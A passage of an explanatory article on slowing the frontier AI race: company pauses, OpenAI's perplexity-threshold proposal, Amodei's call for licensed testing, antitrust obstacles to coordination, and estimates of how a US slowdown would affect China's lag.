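The pauses show that a company can slow down alone despite the competitive pressure described in *Pacing the Frontier*. But both companies also had self-interested reasons to pause. One of Anthropic's aims was to make its next model harder to steal. A developer whose model is stolen also loses its lead, so spending six weeks on security can help it compete. A long delay that mainly protected other people would be stronger evidence that shared danger can slow the race.

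### Agreement or law?

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own. They want developers to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence and to raise the limit as safety improves. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the standards would apply across the industry so that cautious developers wouldn't fall behind.

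OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and lower scores are better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own scores, although doing so could help its competitors.

A limit on perplexity would be harder to verify than a limit on battleships. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between developers, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The measure also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its scores from its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. Its proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company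 that broke it.

Amodei instead wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or release. A legal penalty can make companies keep promises they would break without enforcement. For example, a fine of more than 10 would make both advertising agencies honor an agreement not to buy, as long as someone could detect the purchase.

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditing (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Amodei says the accord also recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. These measures could make companies' progress easier to see, but the accord doesn't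 specify how fast they should develop AI.

American antitrust law also makes a private agreement risky. A company is generally free to delay its own model, and competitors may lobby Congress together for a law that slows them all. But the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to hold back products looks like a cartel. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could ban price competition among engineers because such competition endangered the public. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

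Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium doesn't need an explicit agreement, because each firm slows down only as long as it sees the other doing so. Companies don't violate the Sherman Act merely by behaving alike without an agreement. But if they announced their plans to get rivals to follow, a court might find that they had agreed.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because slowing down together can be profitable even when there is no danger. In the earlier example, two developers competed for 50 of revenue, together spending 25 and keeping 25. If each halved its spending, they would still divide the same revenue but keep 37.5. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that pacing would let large developers write the rules and keep smaller competitors out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

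### If only the United States slowed down

A law in one country would leave foreign competitors free to race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments planned a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

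The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in December what would happen if American developers slowed down without an agreement with China. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers gain by following closely, which ChinaTalk compares to drafting in a cycle race, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

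ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers didn't train on the outputs of American models. The estimate starts from a calculation by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing capacity as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that training on American outputs lets Chinese developers recover about half of that lead.

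A limit on computing would therefore shrink the American lead less than we might expect. Sixteen is four doublings, so if the relationship is steady, each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American developers gave up half of their computing, their 13-month lead would fall to just under 10. If Chinese developers still made up half of that lead by copying, the actual gap would fall from 6.5 months to about five. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that restrictions on computing, or on using AI to automate AI research, would reduce the American lead but probably not end it.

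The evidence for these figures is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. The figures also depend on Chinese developers remaining short of chips and not getting much more out of each chip than American developers do. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers get much more out of each chip, since developers with more computing power can run more experiments.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against copying have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. If the defences last, the American lead should grow. But Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

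ChinaTalk also considers a policy in which American developers keep building at full speed but wait longer to release their models. Suppose Chinese developers gain six months by following American ones closely, and American developers delay each release by another six months. Chinese developers would then have no new American models to learn from during the delay, so the real gap might stay the same or even grow.

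The American developers would lose some sales during the delay, though ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of that revenue to go to Chinese companies. But the policy wouldn't slow the growth of capability, and the developers would go longer without seeing one another's progress. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, that would make it harder for them to pace one another, unless evaluators inside each company reported on its unreleased models.
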